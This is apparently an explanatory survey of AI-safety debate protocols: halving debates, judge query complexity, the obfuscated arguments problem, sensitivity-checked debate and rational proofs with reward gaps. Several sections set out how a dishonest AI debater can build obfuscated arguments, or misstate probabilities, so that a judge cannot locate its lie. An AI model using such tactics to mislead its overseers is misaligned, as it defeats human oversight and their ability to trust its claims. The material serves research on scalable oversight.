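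The debaters can also use halving to find an error in a long computation. If a deterministic process runs for 2ⁿ steps, A states its final state and its state halfway through, B names the half that contains an error, and after n rounds they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues warn that this fails for random processes, because A can choose the noise so that every step is plausible even though the outcome is extremely improbable, and B then has no wrong step to name.

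### How little the judge has to read

In the halving debate, the judge reads every count that A states along the disputed path. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of this reading is necessary. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate together, that a judge must read to be certain of the right answer.

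Their main tool is cross-examination. A writes down the value of every gate in a circuit with s gates. B then either accepts the list or gives the number of a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ s bits, and three more bits for the values of the gate and its inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits in total.

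The judge's work in a longer debate is also a computation, so A can write that out too. For the halving debate with n = 100, the additions and comparisons take roughly 50,000 gates. If the disputed circuit has 10,000 gates, the total is below 2¹⁷, and the judge needs to read only 20 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that debates in which the judge reads O(log n) bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, the version of PSPACE in which the program also receives a fixed string of polynomial length for each input length. One direction follows from cross-examination, because a polynomial-time judge is a circuit of polynomial size, and the logarithm of a polynomial is O(log n). In the other direction, a judge that reads ℓ bits may choose each position after seeing the previous bits. Each bit can lead to two different next positions, so the judge can reach fewer than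 2^ℓ positions over all possible debates. If ℓ is O(log n), this number is polynomial, so the debaters can leave out the rest of the transcript and a table of polynomial size can replace the judge.

The same count gives a lower bound of log₂ n on the number of bits the judge must read if the answer can depend on any of the n input bits, because the judge must be able to reach each of them. Letting the judge flip coins and err a third of the time lowers this bound by at most 3.

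For an input of a million bits, the lower bound is about 20 bits, which is the figure the paper's conclusion mentions. The upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit and would be 43 bits for a circuit with n² gates. The judge could read either amount in seconds.

In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed that a judge who flips O(log n) coins can decide every PSPACE problem after reading a constant number of bits of the debate. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the constant doesn't include the bits their judge reads from the input. The proof builds on the PCP theorem, by which a verifier can check a suitably written proof of an NP statement from a constant number of its bits. According to Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient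 Debate*, both that theorem and IP = PSPACE fail once the computation can query a black box. Cross-examination still works in that setting, because if the disputed step is a human judgment, the judge can put that one question to a person. The 2026 paper leaves open how such questions affect the total.

### Debaters who cannot count

The bottleneck is therefore the debaters' computation, not reading. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and in the halving debate an honest A must solve the exact threshold question before it can say anything. Irving and colleagues noted that even in a debate about the mean of a large data set, the debaters must compute the means of smaller and smaller subsets.

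Suppose A estimates the count for a 100-bit circuit from a million samples. The typical error is about 6 × 10²⁶ inputs, so under the exact rules A would almost certainly lose even if its verdict were right. A's total is wrong, and its counts for both halves very probably are too, so B can name either one. Once 20 undecided bits remain, B can try all of the remaining inputs, about a million, and locate an error exactly.

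If the judge accepts counts that only roughly add up, false claims can get through. With a tolerance of 1%, A can overstate the total by one and give the true count for each half, which leaves B nothing to dispute. With a guaranteed margin of 1/6, a false verdict would require a much larger lie. A's count for at least one half would then be wrong by at least a sixth of the number of inputs in that half. B could detect this by sampling, but running the circuit 83 times would answer the question without a debate.

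The hardest case for B is when A's counts are wrong only along a single path. B may know that the total is false but not which half to name. If B guesses in every round, it reaches the error with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for n = 100. A does not need to know where the error is either, as an example with factoring shows.

For example, a circuit might accept a number from 2 to 9 if it divides 91. It accepts only 7, so the true count is 1. A claims that the count is 0, which would make 91 prime, since every composite number has a divisor between 2 and its square root. A can defend this claim without calculation by answering 0 for every half. That answer is correct for 2 to 5 but wrong for 6 to 9.

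B can tell that the total is wrong without knowing the divisor. By Fermat's little theorem, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 64. B can't tell from this remainder whether to name 2 to 5 or 6 to 9.

With eight candidates, B can try them all. If the number is the product of two secret primes of about 1,024 bits each, there are about 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates, and a random path finds the factor with probability about 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. Efficient primality tests still show that the number is composite. A debater that could reliably name the right half could follow its own answers for about a thousand rounds and read off a factor, which would break the RSA cryptosystem. Adding the extra bit from the proof that PP contains NP turns this into an exact threshold question. A claims that the acceptance probability is exactly one half, but the number of accepting inputs is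 actually one more than half the total.

Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The factoring debate is a counterexample for bounded debaters. More generally, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that finding the flawed subproblem can take far more computation than creating the subproblems.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

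Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this difficulty in 2020 while testing debate with human debaters and judges. They called it the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. An obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through a few flawed steps. Neither debater knows where those steps are, and the argument is too long for a random search to find them. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

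Their illustration is a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, has any prime factors. The honest debater presents a primality test and a proof of its correctness. The dishonest debater argues that there is no factor below some number X and none above it, choosing X so that both claims look equally doubtful. When the honest debater replies that one of these claims must be false, the dishonest debater can reply that one of the steps in the correctness proof must be false.

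Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat a judge. An honest debater might convince the judge that people can check the proof of a primality test far more easily than they can find factors, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They were more worried about arguments without such an obvious difference.

A debater can use a construction from logic to produce many assertions of which exactly one is false. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement S that neither side can settle and asserts both "S" and "S implies F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if S is true and the first if S is false. To defend either assertion G, the debater picks a new statement T and asserts "T implies G" and "if T implies G, then G". If G is true, both are true, and if G is false, exactly one is false. After n rounds there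 are 2ⁿ assertions, exactly one of which is false. This is the worst case of the halving debate, and the debater can build it without knowing which assertion is false.

The human debates used physics questions, including problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano had already changed the rules to deal with evasive answers, ambiguous wording and misleading implications. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could still build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied.

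Honest arguments in these debates were also long and fragile. Two of them had already reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. At the steps where the debaters disagreed, the widest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Such small doubts are enough to reject a conclusion, because 25 steps that each have a 4% chance of error will contain one error on average.

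This evidence consists of worked examples, without win rates. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, and the answer was "Not systematically". The examples do show that the problem can arise in ordinary language and outside cryptography.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it, either because the argument is short or because many steps would have to be wrong to overturn it. Limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces what debate can decide from PSPACE to MA, where one side has to write out a full proof of polynomial length. Nobody knows such a proof for exact counts. Later protocols for bounded debaters accept this limit or restrict how much a verdict may depend on any single step.

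*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models the problem with two oracles, one for human judgment and one for the AI systems' knowledge. The second oracle can also return "I don't know". If it returns this for every subproblem, A can make up all the results and get only one wrong, and B has to check every subproblem to find the error.

The post also suggests a way for B to expose such bluffing in the factoring example. B multiplies two primes it has chosen and asks a fresh copy of A about the factors of the product. If the copy claims an interval contains no factors when B knows it contains one, B can prove it wrong. This requires B to generate problems that resemble the disputed one and whose solutions it knows, which is infeasible for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions. The copy could also admit that it doesn't know. That would count against A only if the new problem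 were as hard as the disputed one, and the researchers say they don't know how to formalize this assumption usefully.

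## How wrong subclaims flip a verdict near the threshold

An obfuscated argument succeeds because a single hidden error can reverse its conclusion. Other arguments reach the same conclusion despite many errors, and a debater can find a flaw in them with far less searching. The difference depends on the margin, which here means the distance between the answers to the subclaims and the point where the verdict would change. The margin matters even when a debater writes out every step, if the judge's answers are partly random.

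### A judge whose answers are random

The debates in the last section rely on a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question. In their paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead model human judgment as a random process in which each question goes to a randomly chosen person. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater runs in polynomial time and the judge does much less work than that. One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step in the review is to judge whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, and perhaps three quarters of people would say it does.

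A program that asks such questions has an acceptance probability even if it never flips a coin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume the same gap as in BPP, so this probability is never between 1/3 and 2/3.

If people's answers never varied, debater A could write out the whole computation and B could point to a wrong step, as in cross-examination. With random answers, A can misstate every probability slightly. Suppose 1,000 people are each certain of their answer, and the program accepts if the number of yes answers is odd. If A shifts every probability by 0.001, each shift is hard to detect, but the program gives the wrong result 43% of the time. If the program instead asks one randomly chosen person and reports the answer, the same shifts change its acceptance probability by at most 0.001.

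Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the program to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probabilities of the judge's answers change by at most δ, the program's acceptance probability changes by less than K × δ. K is about 1 for the program that asks one person and about 1,000 for the odd-or-even program. For a program with T steps, K is at most proportional to T.

The debate follows the program step by step:

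1. A states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1.
2. A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. The next bit is 1 if the result is at most the probability that A stated.
3. B may stop the debate and challenge that probability. The judge then estimates it by putting the question to many people, and A loses if the estimate is too far from A's number.
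4. If B never challenges, the last bit of the computation is the verdict.

The result of the second step is uniformly random as long as one of the two debaters is honest, so A can't choose the noise. A's ability to choose it was the weakness of the halving debate for random processes.

The judge's estimate has to be accurate to within a small fraction of 1/K. The proof lets A misstate each probability by up to about 1/(150K), so all the misstatements together change the outcome by less than 1/150. This is well within the gap, and the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions for the judge is proportional to K² and otherwise doesn't depend on the length of the computation. But the constant is large, partly because it includes the factor 150². With K = 1, the published formula gives about 20 million questions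 for one challenge.

The judge saves work over answering every question in the program only if K is much smaller than √T. A close vote doesn't meet this condition. Suppose n people vote and each is about equally likely to vote yes or no. Shifting every probability by δ changes the expected number of yes votes by nδ, while the actual number has a standard deviation of about √n/2. K is therefore about 0.8√n and K² is about 0.64n, so the judge saves little or no work over asking everyone.

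A smaller gap would require more questions. If the program's acceptance probability could come within ε of one half, each step would have to be accurate to about ε/K, and the judge would need on the order of K²/ε² questions, which is K² times the 1/ε² of the sampling law.

Honest debaters must also work through all T steps. This is impractical for a long computation, so later protocols return to recursive debate, where a debater states the answers to subclaims and defends only the ones the debate examines. Such a debate needs a limit on how much a few wrong answers can affect the verdict.

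### Fractional block sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li et al., October 2026) takes this limit from query complexity theory. Suppose a debater, Alice, splits a claim into q subclaims and states an answer to each. An aggregator, such as AND or majority, combines the answers into a verdict. A set of answers is a sensitive block if flipping all of them changes the verdict.

The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the largest total weight that we can distribute over the sensitive blocks without overloading any single answer:

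ρ = the maximum of Σ w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each answer i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

This is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. The dual puts weights on the answers instead of the blocks:

ρ = the minimum of Σ tᵢ, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block B, the weights of the answers in B add up to at least 1.

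*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing blocks and the second as hitting every block. If weights for the two programs have the same total, that total is ρ.

ρ also bounds the probability of a wrong verdict. If each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors may be correlated in any way, then the verdict is wrong with probability at most ρε, and ρ is the smallest number for which this always holds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property ρ-stability in their paper on prover-estimator debate and prove that it is equivalent to a bound on fractional block sensitivity. In the proof, they choose one sensitive block at random, picking block B with probability ε × w_B, and make all the answers in it wrong. The Lipschitz constant K is a similar measure for answers that vary independently.

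The concept predates its use in debate. According to *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026), it comes from papers by Avishay Tal in 2013 and by Justin Gilmer, Michael Saks and Srikanth Srinivasan in 2016. Scott Aaronson had already introduced a measure that is equivalent up to a constant factor, the number of queries a randomized verifier needs to check an untrusted proof. *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) uses a version for real-valued functions to settle a question about the limits of quantum speedups.

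### Majority and AND

For a majority vote, we can calculate ρ by hand. Let q be odd, and suppose Alice says that a of the q subclaims are true, where a is more than half. The verdict changes when at most (q − 1)/2 yes answers remain. A sensitive block must therefore contain at least

m = a − (q − 1)/2

of the yes answers. In the dual, we give each yes answer the weight 1/m and each no answer the weight 0. Every sensitive block then has a weight of at least 1, and the total is a/m. In the original program, we give equal weights to all groups of m yes answers and scale them so that each yes answer has a load of exactly 1. The a answers then carry a load of a in total. Since every group contributes its weight to m answers, the weights of the groups add up to a/m. The totals match, so

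ρ = a / (a − (q − 1)/2).

The table shows ρ for a majority vote on 99 subclaims.

| Yes answers | Wrong yes answers that reverse the verdict | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.45 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.17 |
| 51 | 2 | 25.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

At most three non-overlapping groups of 17 fit in 66 yes answers. The fractional weights allow overlapping groups, which gives 3.88 instead of 3.

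With many subclaims and a margin of ε above one half, the formula is close to 1 + 1/(2ε). This gives 4 for a margin of 1/6, the value Li and colleagues use when two thirds of the papers on a topic support a claim. A margin of 0.01 gives 51.

AND is as sensitive as possible when Alice says that all q subclaims are true. Each answer is a sensitive block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1, and ρ is q. If Alice instead says that the AND is false, she must give at least one subclaim as false. Reversing her verdict requires flipping every answer she gave as false, so a weight of 1 on any one of them is enough, and ρ is 1. A single counterexample is therefore much easier to check than a long chain of necessary steps. If the verdict depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd, ρ is always q.

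### A debate with a sensitivity check

Li and colleagues turn the dual weights into instructions for the second debater, Bob. Before the debate, everyone agrees on the aggregator, the number of levels d and a limit for ρ. Alice states her answer to the main question, and each level then proceeds as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and states an answer to each. She loses if the aggregator doesn't turn these answers into the answer she is defending.
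2. Bob solves the dual linear program for her answers. If ρ is above the limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. Alice defends her answer to it at the next level.

After d levels, the judge answers the last subclaim directly, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion when in fact most do not. Bob weights all 66 equally, so he picks one at random. At least 17 of her yes answers must be wrong, so he finds a wrong one with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, as few as one of those answers could be wrong, in which case Bob finds it with probability 1/50. A limit of 4 would rule out the second argument immediately.

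The general proof takes a few lines. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false, and let W be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly. If we corrected all the answers in W, the aggregator would return the true answer to the claim, which differs from hers. W is therefore a sensitive block, and its dual weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a member of W with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend another false answer, and the same argument applies at the next level. The judge therefore catches a false main answer with probability at least

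(1/ρ)ᵈ = ρ⁻ᵈ,

whatever strategy Alice uses.

Bob only needs to understand the aggregator well enough to calculate the weights, and doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are wrong. Calculating the weights is easy for majority, but a complicated aggregator can have up to 2^q sensitive blocks, so the calculation may only be practical with few subclaims.

An honest Alice never loses if she can answer all the subclaims and can split each claim in a way that stays within the limit. A single loss therefore means that her answer was wrong or her argument was too sensitive, so repeated debates need no majority vote. Li and colleagues also prove that the honest strategy is each debater's best choice on every individual question, whatever the other debater does.

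With three levels and ρ = 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, and about 290 debates are enough to expose it with 99% probability. With ρ = 50, the minimum chance falls to 1 in 125,000, and the number of debates needed rises to about 576,000. The table compares these values with the number of final subclaims in the full tree.

| | 3 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 4 | 64 | 1.05 million |
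| ρ = 50 | 125,000 | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Full tree with 99 subclaims per claim | 970,299 | 9.0 × 10¹⁹ |

For the close vote, running 576,000 debates is not much less work than checking all 970,299 final subclaims. With ρ = 4, the reduction in work is large, and it grows with the number of levels.

These figures describe the debaters' work as well as the judge's. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate could leave the judge only one question to answer, because Alice could write out the full tree and Bob could name a wrong entry. An AI system could write out a tree with 970,299 entries, but not one with 9.0 × 10¹⁹.

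A limit on ρ is not enough without a limit on the number of levels. In the factoring example, each claim that a range contains no divisor is an AND of two subclaims, so ρ is only 2 and Alice's argument passes the check. But the debate has about 1,000 levels, so Bob would almost never find the divisor. If the rules allow only three levels, the judge must rule on an eighth of the range, which is also infeasible for a person.

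### Why no other protocol does much better

The dependence on ρᵈ is unavoidable if the judge is a black box. Li and colleagues prove this by combining the judge and an honest Bob into one checker, which is given the entire tree of subclaims but must ask questions to determine which of the final ones are true. Suppose every claim in the tree has sensitivity at least ρ. Then for any checker that asks at most m questions, some change to the judge's answers reverses the correct verdict but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρᵈ.

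The proof works like the earlier ones in which a verifier rarely queries the one string that matters. In the vote with 66 yes answers, we pick 17 of the 66 papers at random and make them false, which reverses the verdict. Each paper has only a 17/66 chance of being changed, so a checker that reads m papers reads at most 17m/66 changed ones on average. This average is taken over all groups of 17, so there is some group for which the checker has at most a 17m/66 chance of reading any paper in it. The checker behaves exactly as before until it reads a changed paper.

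In a deeper tree, we repeat the random choice at each level, picking a sensitive block of subclaims, then a sensitive block below each of those, and so on to the bottom. A final subclaim changes only if our choices include it and every claim above it, which has probability at most ρ⁻ᵈ. A checker that is right 99% of the time in both cases therefore needs at least 0.98 × ρᵈ questions. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, this is 63 questions, so the protocol is within a small factor of the best possible one.

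The bound applies to each tree separately, and splitting the same claim another way may give a lower ρ and so require fewer questions. The proof also requires all the final questions to be different, because a checker needs to ask only one if they are all the same. It also assumes that the checker doesn't know how the judge's answers relate to each other. Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols would have to relax the black-box assumption, though they consider it implausible that anyone could read human judgment like computer code.

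The halving debate doesn't contradict the bound, although its judge runs the circuit only once. The bound also counts Bob's own questions, and in the halving debate Bob has to know in advance where the error is.

### What the bound means for exact counts

The formula from Li and colleagues can also be applied to the halving debate, though they do not discuss counting. A false total requires a false count for at least one half, so the aggregator is an AND of two subclaims and ρ = 2. The debate has n levels for n input bits. With these values, the formula gives the same 2⁻ⁿ as guessing a half in every round, so exposing a false count can take around 2ⁿ debates, as many as there are inputs.

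Splitting the inputs into more parts doesn't help. With 1,024 parts at each level, a 100-bit circuit needs only ten levels instead of 100, but ρ rises from 2 to 1,024, and 1,024¹⁰ is again 2¹⁰⁰.

Halving is wasteful if there is a gap, because it demands exact counts that the verdict doesn't need. We can instead treat the threshold question as one big vote in which every input is a subclaim. If a fraction p of the inputs are accepted, reversing the verdict "more than half" requires changing at least a fraction p − 1/2 of all the answers. The sensitivity is therefore

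ρ = p / (p − 1/2),

which is the acceptance probability divided by the margin. When p is 2/3, ρ is 4, whether the circuit has ten input bits or 100. Nobody could write down 2¹⁰⁰ answers for Bob to check, but nobody has to, since running the circuit on random inputs settles the question.

When the circuit accepts exactly one more than half of its inputs, ρ is 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1. If each input requires asking a human judge a different question, the lower bound then applies to every way of dividing up the inputs. No protocol can verify the verdict with far fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹ questions, unless the debaters already know many of the answers. For an ordinary circuit without human answers, the bound does not apply to protocols that use the circuit's description, such as sum-check.

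### Stable evidence that nobody can compute

Sum-check also proves an exact count, but it rarely misses even a single error, because the polynomial spreads the error over almost the whole field. Geoffrey Irving connects this with stability in a comment under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). He writes that if debaters could replace a problem with its multilinear extension over a finite field, there would always be plenty of independent evidence, which would make any argument stable.

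A multilinear extension is the polynomial that agrees with a table of answers at all 0/1 inputs and has degree at most 1 in each variable. For the person who answered no to question 00 and yes to the other three, it is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. If the answer to question 11 changes to no, the polynomial becomes x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The two tables differ in one of their four entries, but the polynomials differ by x₁x₂, which is nonzero unless x₁ or x₂ is 0. In the field with 101 elements, they disagree at 10,000 of the 10,201 points. Alice could therefore replace a table in which one wrong answer matters with thousands of subclaims about the polynomial's values. If the table had a wrong entry, about 98% of those subclaims would be false, so Bob could find the error by checking almost any one of them.

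But each value, like H(10, 3) earlier, generally depends on every entry in the table, so with 100-bit questions neither Alice nor Bob could compute one. Irving says this is why the theory of prover-estimator debate also requires the first debater to know how to answer the subclaims correctly. Without that condition, the "silly" step of moving to a finite field would make every argument count as stable, although neither debater could use the resulting evidence.

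### The cost of rejecting true arguments

Li and colleagues consider the sensitivity check a natural restriction when people judge the individual steps. If 50 of 99 papers supported a claim, a person with an independent 2% chance of misjudging each paper would get the majority verdict wrong about 35% of the time. If 66 papers supported it, the chance of a wrong verdict would be less than one in a trillion.

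Independent errors are the favourable case. In the worst case, the person misjudges exactly one of the 50 supporting papers on each of 50 attempts, and a different one each time. Each paper still has an error rate of 2%, but the verdict is always wrong. With 66 supporting papers, no pattern of errors at that rate can make the verdict wrong more than 7.8% of the time, because ρ is 3.88. This limit is a strong argument for the check, since people's errors often follow patterns. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that human biases are highly correlated between judges and over time.

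The check also rejects some true claims. If exactly 50 of 99 papers are right and Alice says so, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the same consequence in prover-estimator debate. They argue that a protocol has to reject such arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. The lower bound supports this for any judge who can't ask roughly ρᵈ questions. But Alice needs only one stable argument, so she can look for different evidence, such as a large new trial.

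Mathematical proofs are the clearest case where this may not work, because every step has to be correct. A proof with 1,000 steps is an AND with ρ = 1,000, and checking it through debate takes as much work as checking every step. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes raised this objection to an earlier definition of stability, writing that it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use debate for the less precise ones. This would remove the problem for claims that people can state formally, but a chain of 1,000 legal or historical inferences would remain as fragile as before.

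Having only a few critical steps does less harm. AISI points out that most practical computations contain at least one, such as deciding what the question means before collecting evidence. Suppose a claim holds only if Alice has interpreted the question correctly and most of 99 papers support her, and she says that 66 do. The interpretation is a sensitive block by itself, so it needs a weight of 1. The papers need 3.88 as before, which makes ρ = 4.88. Bob checks the interpretation about a fifth of the time and otherwise checks one of the papers. Allowing different weights is one advantage over the robustness condition of Chen and colleagues, which in effect gives every answer the same weight. Under that condition, the one critical answer would mean that all 100 answers need a weight of 1, for a total of 100.

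How often true claims have stable arguments is an empirical question, and there is little evidence so far. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also thinks it is easy to find true claims without stable arguments. For example, a model that learned a language without any translated texts may have learned enough to identify the right translation without having a compact argument for it that a person could follow.

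Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, proposes a test with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could present a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence would look like in this test.

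## Rewarding reported probabilities instead of verdicts

In the debate with a sensitivity check, Alice either wins or loses, and she loses if her claim is false or if it is true but rests on fragile evidence. A verifier can instead reward a reported probability, using a rule under which reporting the true value earns the most on average. Such a rule makes it worthwhile to report even an exact count honestly. But the advantage of honesty depends on the margin, and for the hardest threshold questions it is too small to notice.

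### Paying for a count

*Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) assumes that the prover wants to earn as much as possible, rather than being honest or malicious. Suppose a circuit accepts a fraction p of its inputs, and the prover knows p.

1. The prover reports a number q as the acceptance probability.
2. The verifier runs the circuit on one random input and sets b = 1 if it accepts and b = 0 if it rejects.
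3. The verifier pays the prover 1 − (b − q)².

The payment rule is a form of the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. The prover receives 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and 1 − q² with probability 1 − p. The expected payment is therefore

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, so the prover's expected reward is highest when it reports q = p. Any other report lowers the expected reward by (q − p)².

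The three-bit circuit from the beginning accepts 4 of its 8 inputs. If the prover reports 5/8, it receives 55/64 when the circuit accepts and 39/64 when it rejects, an average of 47/64. If it honestly reports 1/2, it always receives 48/64. The false report lowers the average reward by 1/64, which is the square of its error, 1/8.

Azar and Micali's rule pays twice these amounts, so a false report costs 2(q − p)². The method also works for more than two outcomes. *Rational proofs for quantum computing* (2018) shows that, under the Brier score, a false report then costs the sum of the squared errors in all the probabilities. A client who can only draw samples from a distribution can therefore buy a description of it.

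One message is therefore enough for any PP problem. The prover reports the exact count, and the verifier compares it with half the number of inputs. The verifier never checks the count, relying instead on the prover's self-interest. A classical one-message proof cannot do this for every PP problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. With any fixed number of rounds, rational proofs decide exactly the problems in the counting hierarchy, which consists of PP, PP with a PP oracle, and so on. With polynomially many rounds, they decide PSPACE, as ordinary interactive proofs do.

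As in the halving debate, the verifier runs the circuit only on an ordinary input, so the circuit can contain human judgments and the proof holds relative to every oracle.

### What a small lie costs

Suppose a circuit with 40 input bits accepts exactly half of its inputs and the prover claims that it accepts one more. The reported probability is off by 2⁻⁴⁰. If the highest payment is one dollar, the lie costs the prover 4⁻⁴⁰ dollars, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵ dollars. To make the lie cost one cent, the verifier would have to offer payments of up to about 10²² dollars.

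If the true probability is guaranteed to be at least 0.1 away from one half, a report on the wrong side of one half is off by at least 0.1. That error costs the reporter at least 0.01 of the highest payment in expectation, or one cent if the highest payment is a dollar.

For a 1% chance of error, sampling takes 230 runs at a margin of 0.1 and 2.8 × 10²⁴ runs at a margin of 2⁻⁴⁰. In both cases, the number of runs is 2.3 divided by the expected reward lost by telling the smallest lie that changes the verdict. Suppose p is 1/2 + ε. An honest report earns 2ε more than a report of 1/2 − ε on each test in which the circuit accepts, and 2ε less on each test in which it rejects. Over many tests, the honest report earns more exactly when acceptances outnumber rejections, so comparing the total rewards is equivalent to taking the majority vote used in sampling.

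A prover who can calculate p doesn't need to see any payments, but when the margin is tiny, an AI system that learns from its payments would need about as many of them as sampling needs runs.

A prover with limited computing power also has little reason to count exactly. For a circuit with 40 input bits, trying every input takes about 10¹² runs. If the prover instead reports the fraction accepted in a million random runs, its expected squared error is p(1 − p) divided by a million, which lowers its expected payment by at most a four-millionth of the highest payment.

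### Which problems keep a noticeable gap

Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, warn that a prover who loses little by being wrong may "get lazy" and return a default answer, so they study protocols that guarantee a minimum loss for a wrong answer. The reward gap, or utility gap, is the difference between the highest expected payment overall and the highest expected payment for any strategy that leads to a wrong verdict. *Sumcheck-based delegation of quantum computing to rational server* (2019) credits the idea to Guo and co-authors. With payments between 0 and 1, a gap is noticeable if it is at least 1/nᵏ for some fixed k, where n is the input length. The gap of 4⁻ⁿ in the counting protocol is not noticeable.

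PP problems probably don't all have one-message protocols with a noticeable gap. If they did, we could decide any PP problem by estimating the best expected payment for each of the two verdicts and seeing which is higher. The verifier can estimate the payment for any single message by sampling, so whether some message earns a given amount is a gapped question of the Merlin–Arthur kind. A program can estimate both best payments with a few such questions. This would place PP inside the polynomial hierarchy, and by Toda's theorem the hierarchy would collapse.

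For NP problems, the gap between the expected payments for right and wrong answers stays large. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) uses a simple payment rule for them. A prover who answers no receives 1/2 without giving a proof. A prover who answers yes must give a proof, and receives 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. If the true answer is yes, a prover who answers no loses 1/2. If the true answer is no, the verifier accepts a false proof with probability at most 1/3, so a prover who answers yes loses at least 1/6 on average. The rule therefore rewards honest no answers, even though they may have no short proofs. However, a prover with limited computing power who can't find a solution will answer no even when one exists.

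The same paper determines exactly which problems can still be solved when the verifier has only logarithmic memory and a logarithmic number of coin flips. With one message and a gap of about 1/γ, these are the problems a polynomial-time program can solve by asking an NP oracle roughly γ questions, all at once. For example, we can find the size of the largest group of mutual acquaintances among 100 people by asking, for each size, whether a group that large exists. This takes 100 questions, so the gap is around 1/100.

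More communication can restore the gap for PP. The prover can prove its count by sum-check and be paid 1 if the verifier accepts, so it loses almost the whole payment if it lies. Chen and co-authors' 2015 paper shows that two provers who can't communicate with each other need only three rounds for a constant gap, even for problems whose solutions are exponentially long. For bounded provers, *Rational Sumchecks* (Guo, Hubacek and colleagues, 2015) gives one-round schemes for every problem in P, extending an earlier result about shallow circuits.

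In the counting protocol, a large payment alone does not indicate the verdict. An honest prover's expected payment is 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.76 whether p is 0.4 or 0.6. The 2018 paper shows that if a noticeable gap separated the expected payments for yes and no answers, the verifier could turn the rational proof into a classical one by accepting with probability equal to the payment.

When the answers come from a black box, extra rounds can't restore the gap for exact majority questions. Suppose a person can answer N different questions, and we ask whether more than half of the answers are yes. One person says yes to exactly half, and another gives the same answers except for one extra yes. A verifier that asks only m questions will usually miss the one on which they differ. A prover can therefore take the strategy that works best for one person, use it for the other, and earn almost the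 same payment for a wrong verdict.

If the reward gap is g, the best payment for each person in a pair would have to exceed the best payment for the other by almost g, which is impossible unless g is tiny. Averaging over all pairs gives g < 2m/N, where m is the number of questions the verifier asks and N is the number of possible questions. With 2⁴⁰ possible questions and a verifier that asks a thousand, the gap is below 2 × 10⁻⁹, however many messages the prover and verifier exchange. The argument also covers several provers who share the payment. It doesn't apply to opposed debaters, because one of them can lead the judge to the disputed question, but in the halving debate this requires debaters who can count.

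### Prover-estimator debate

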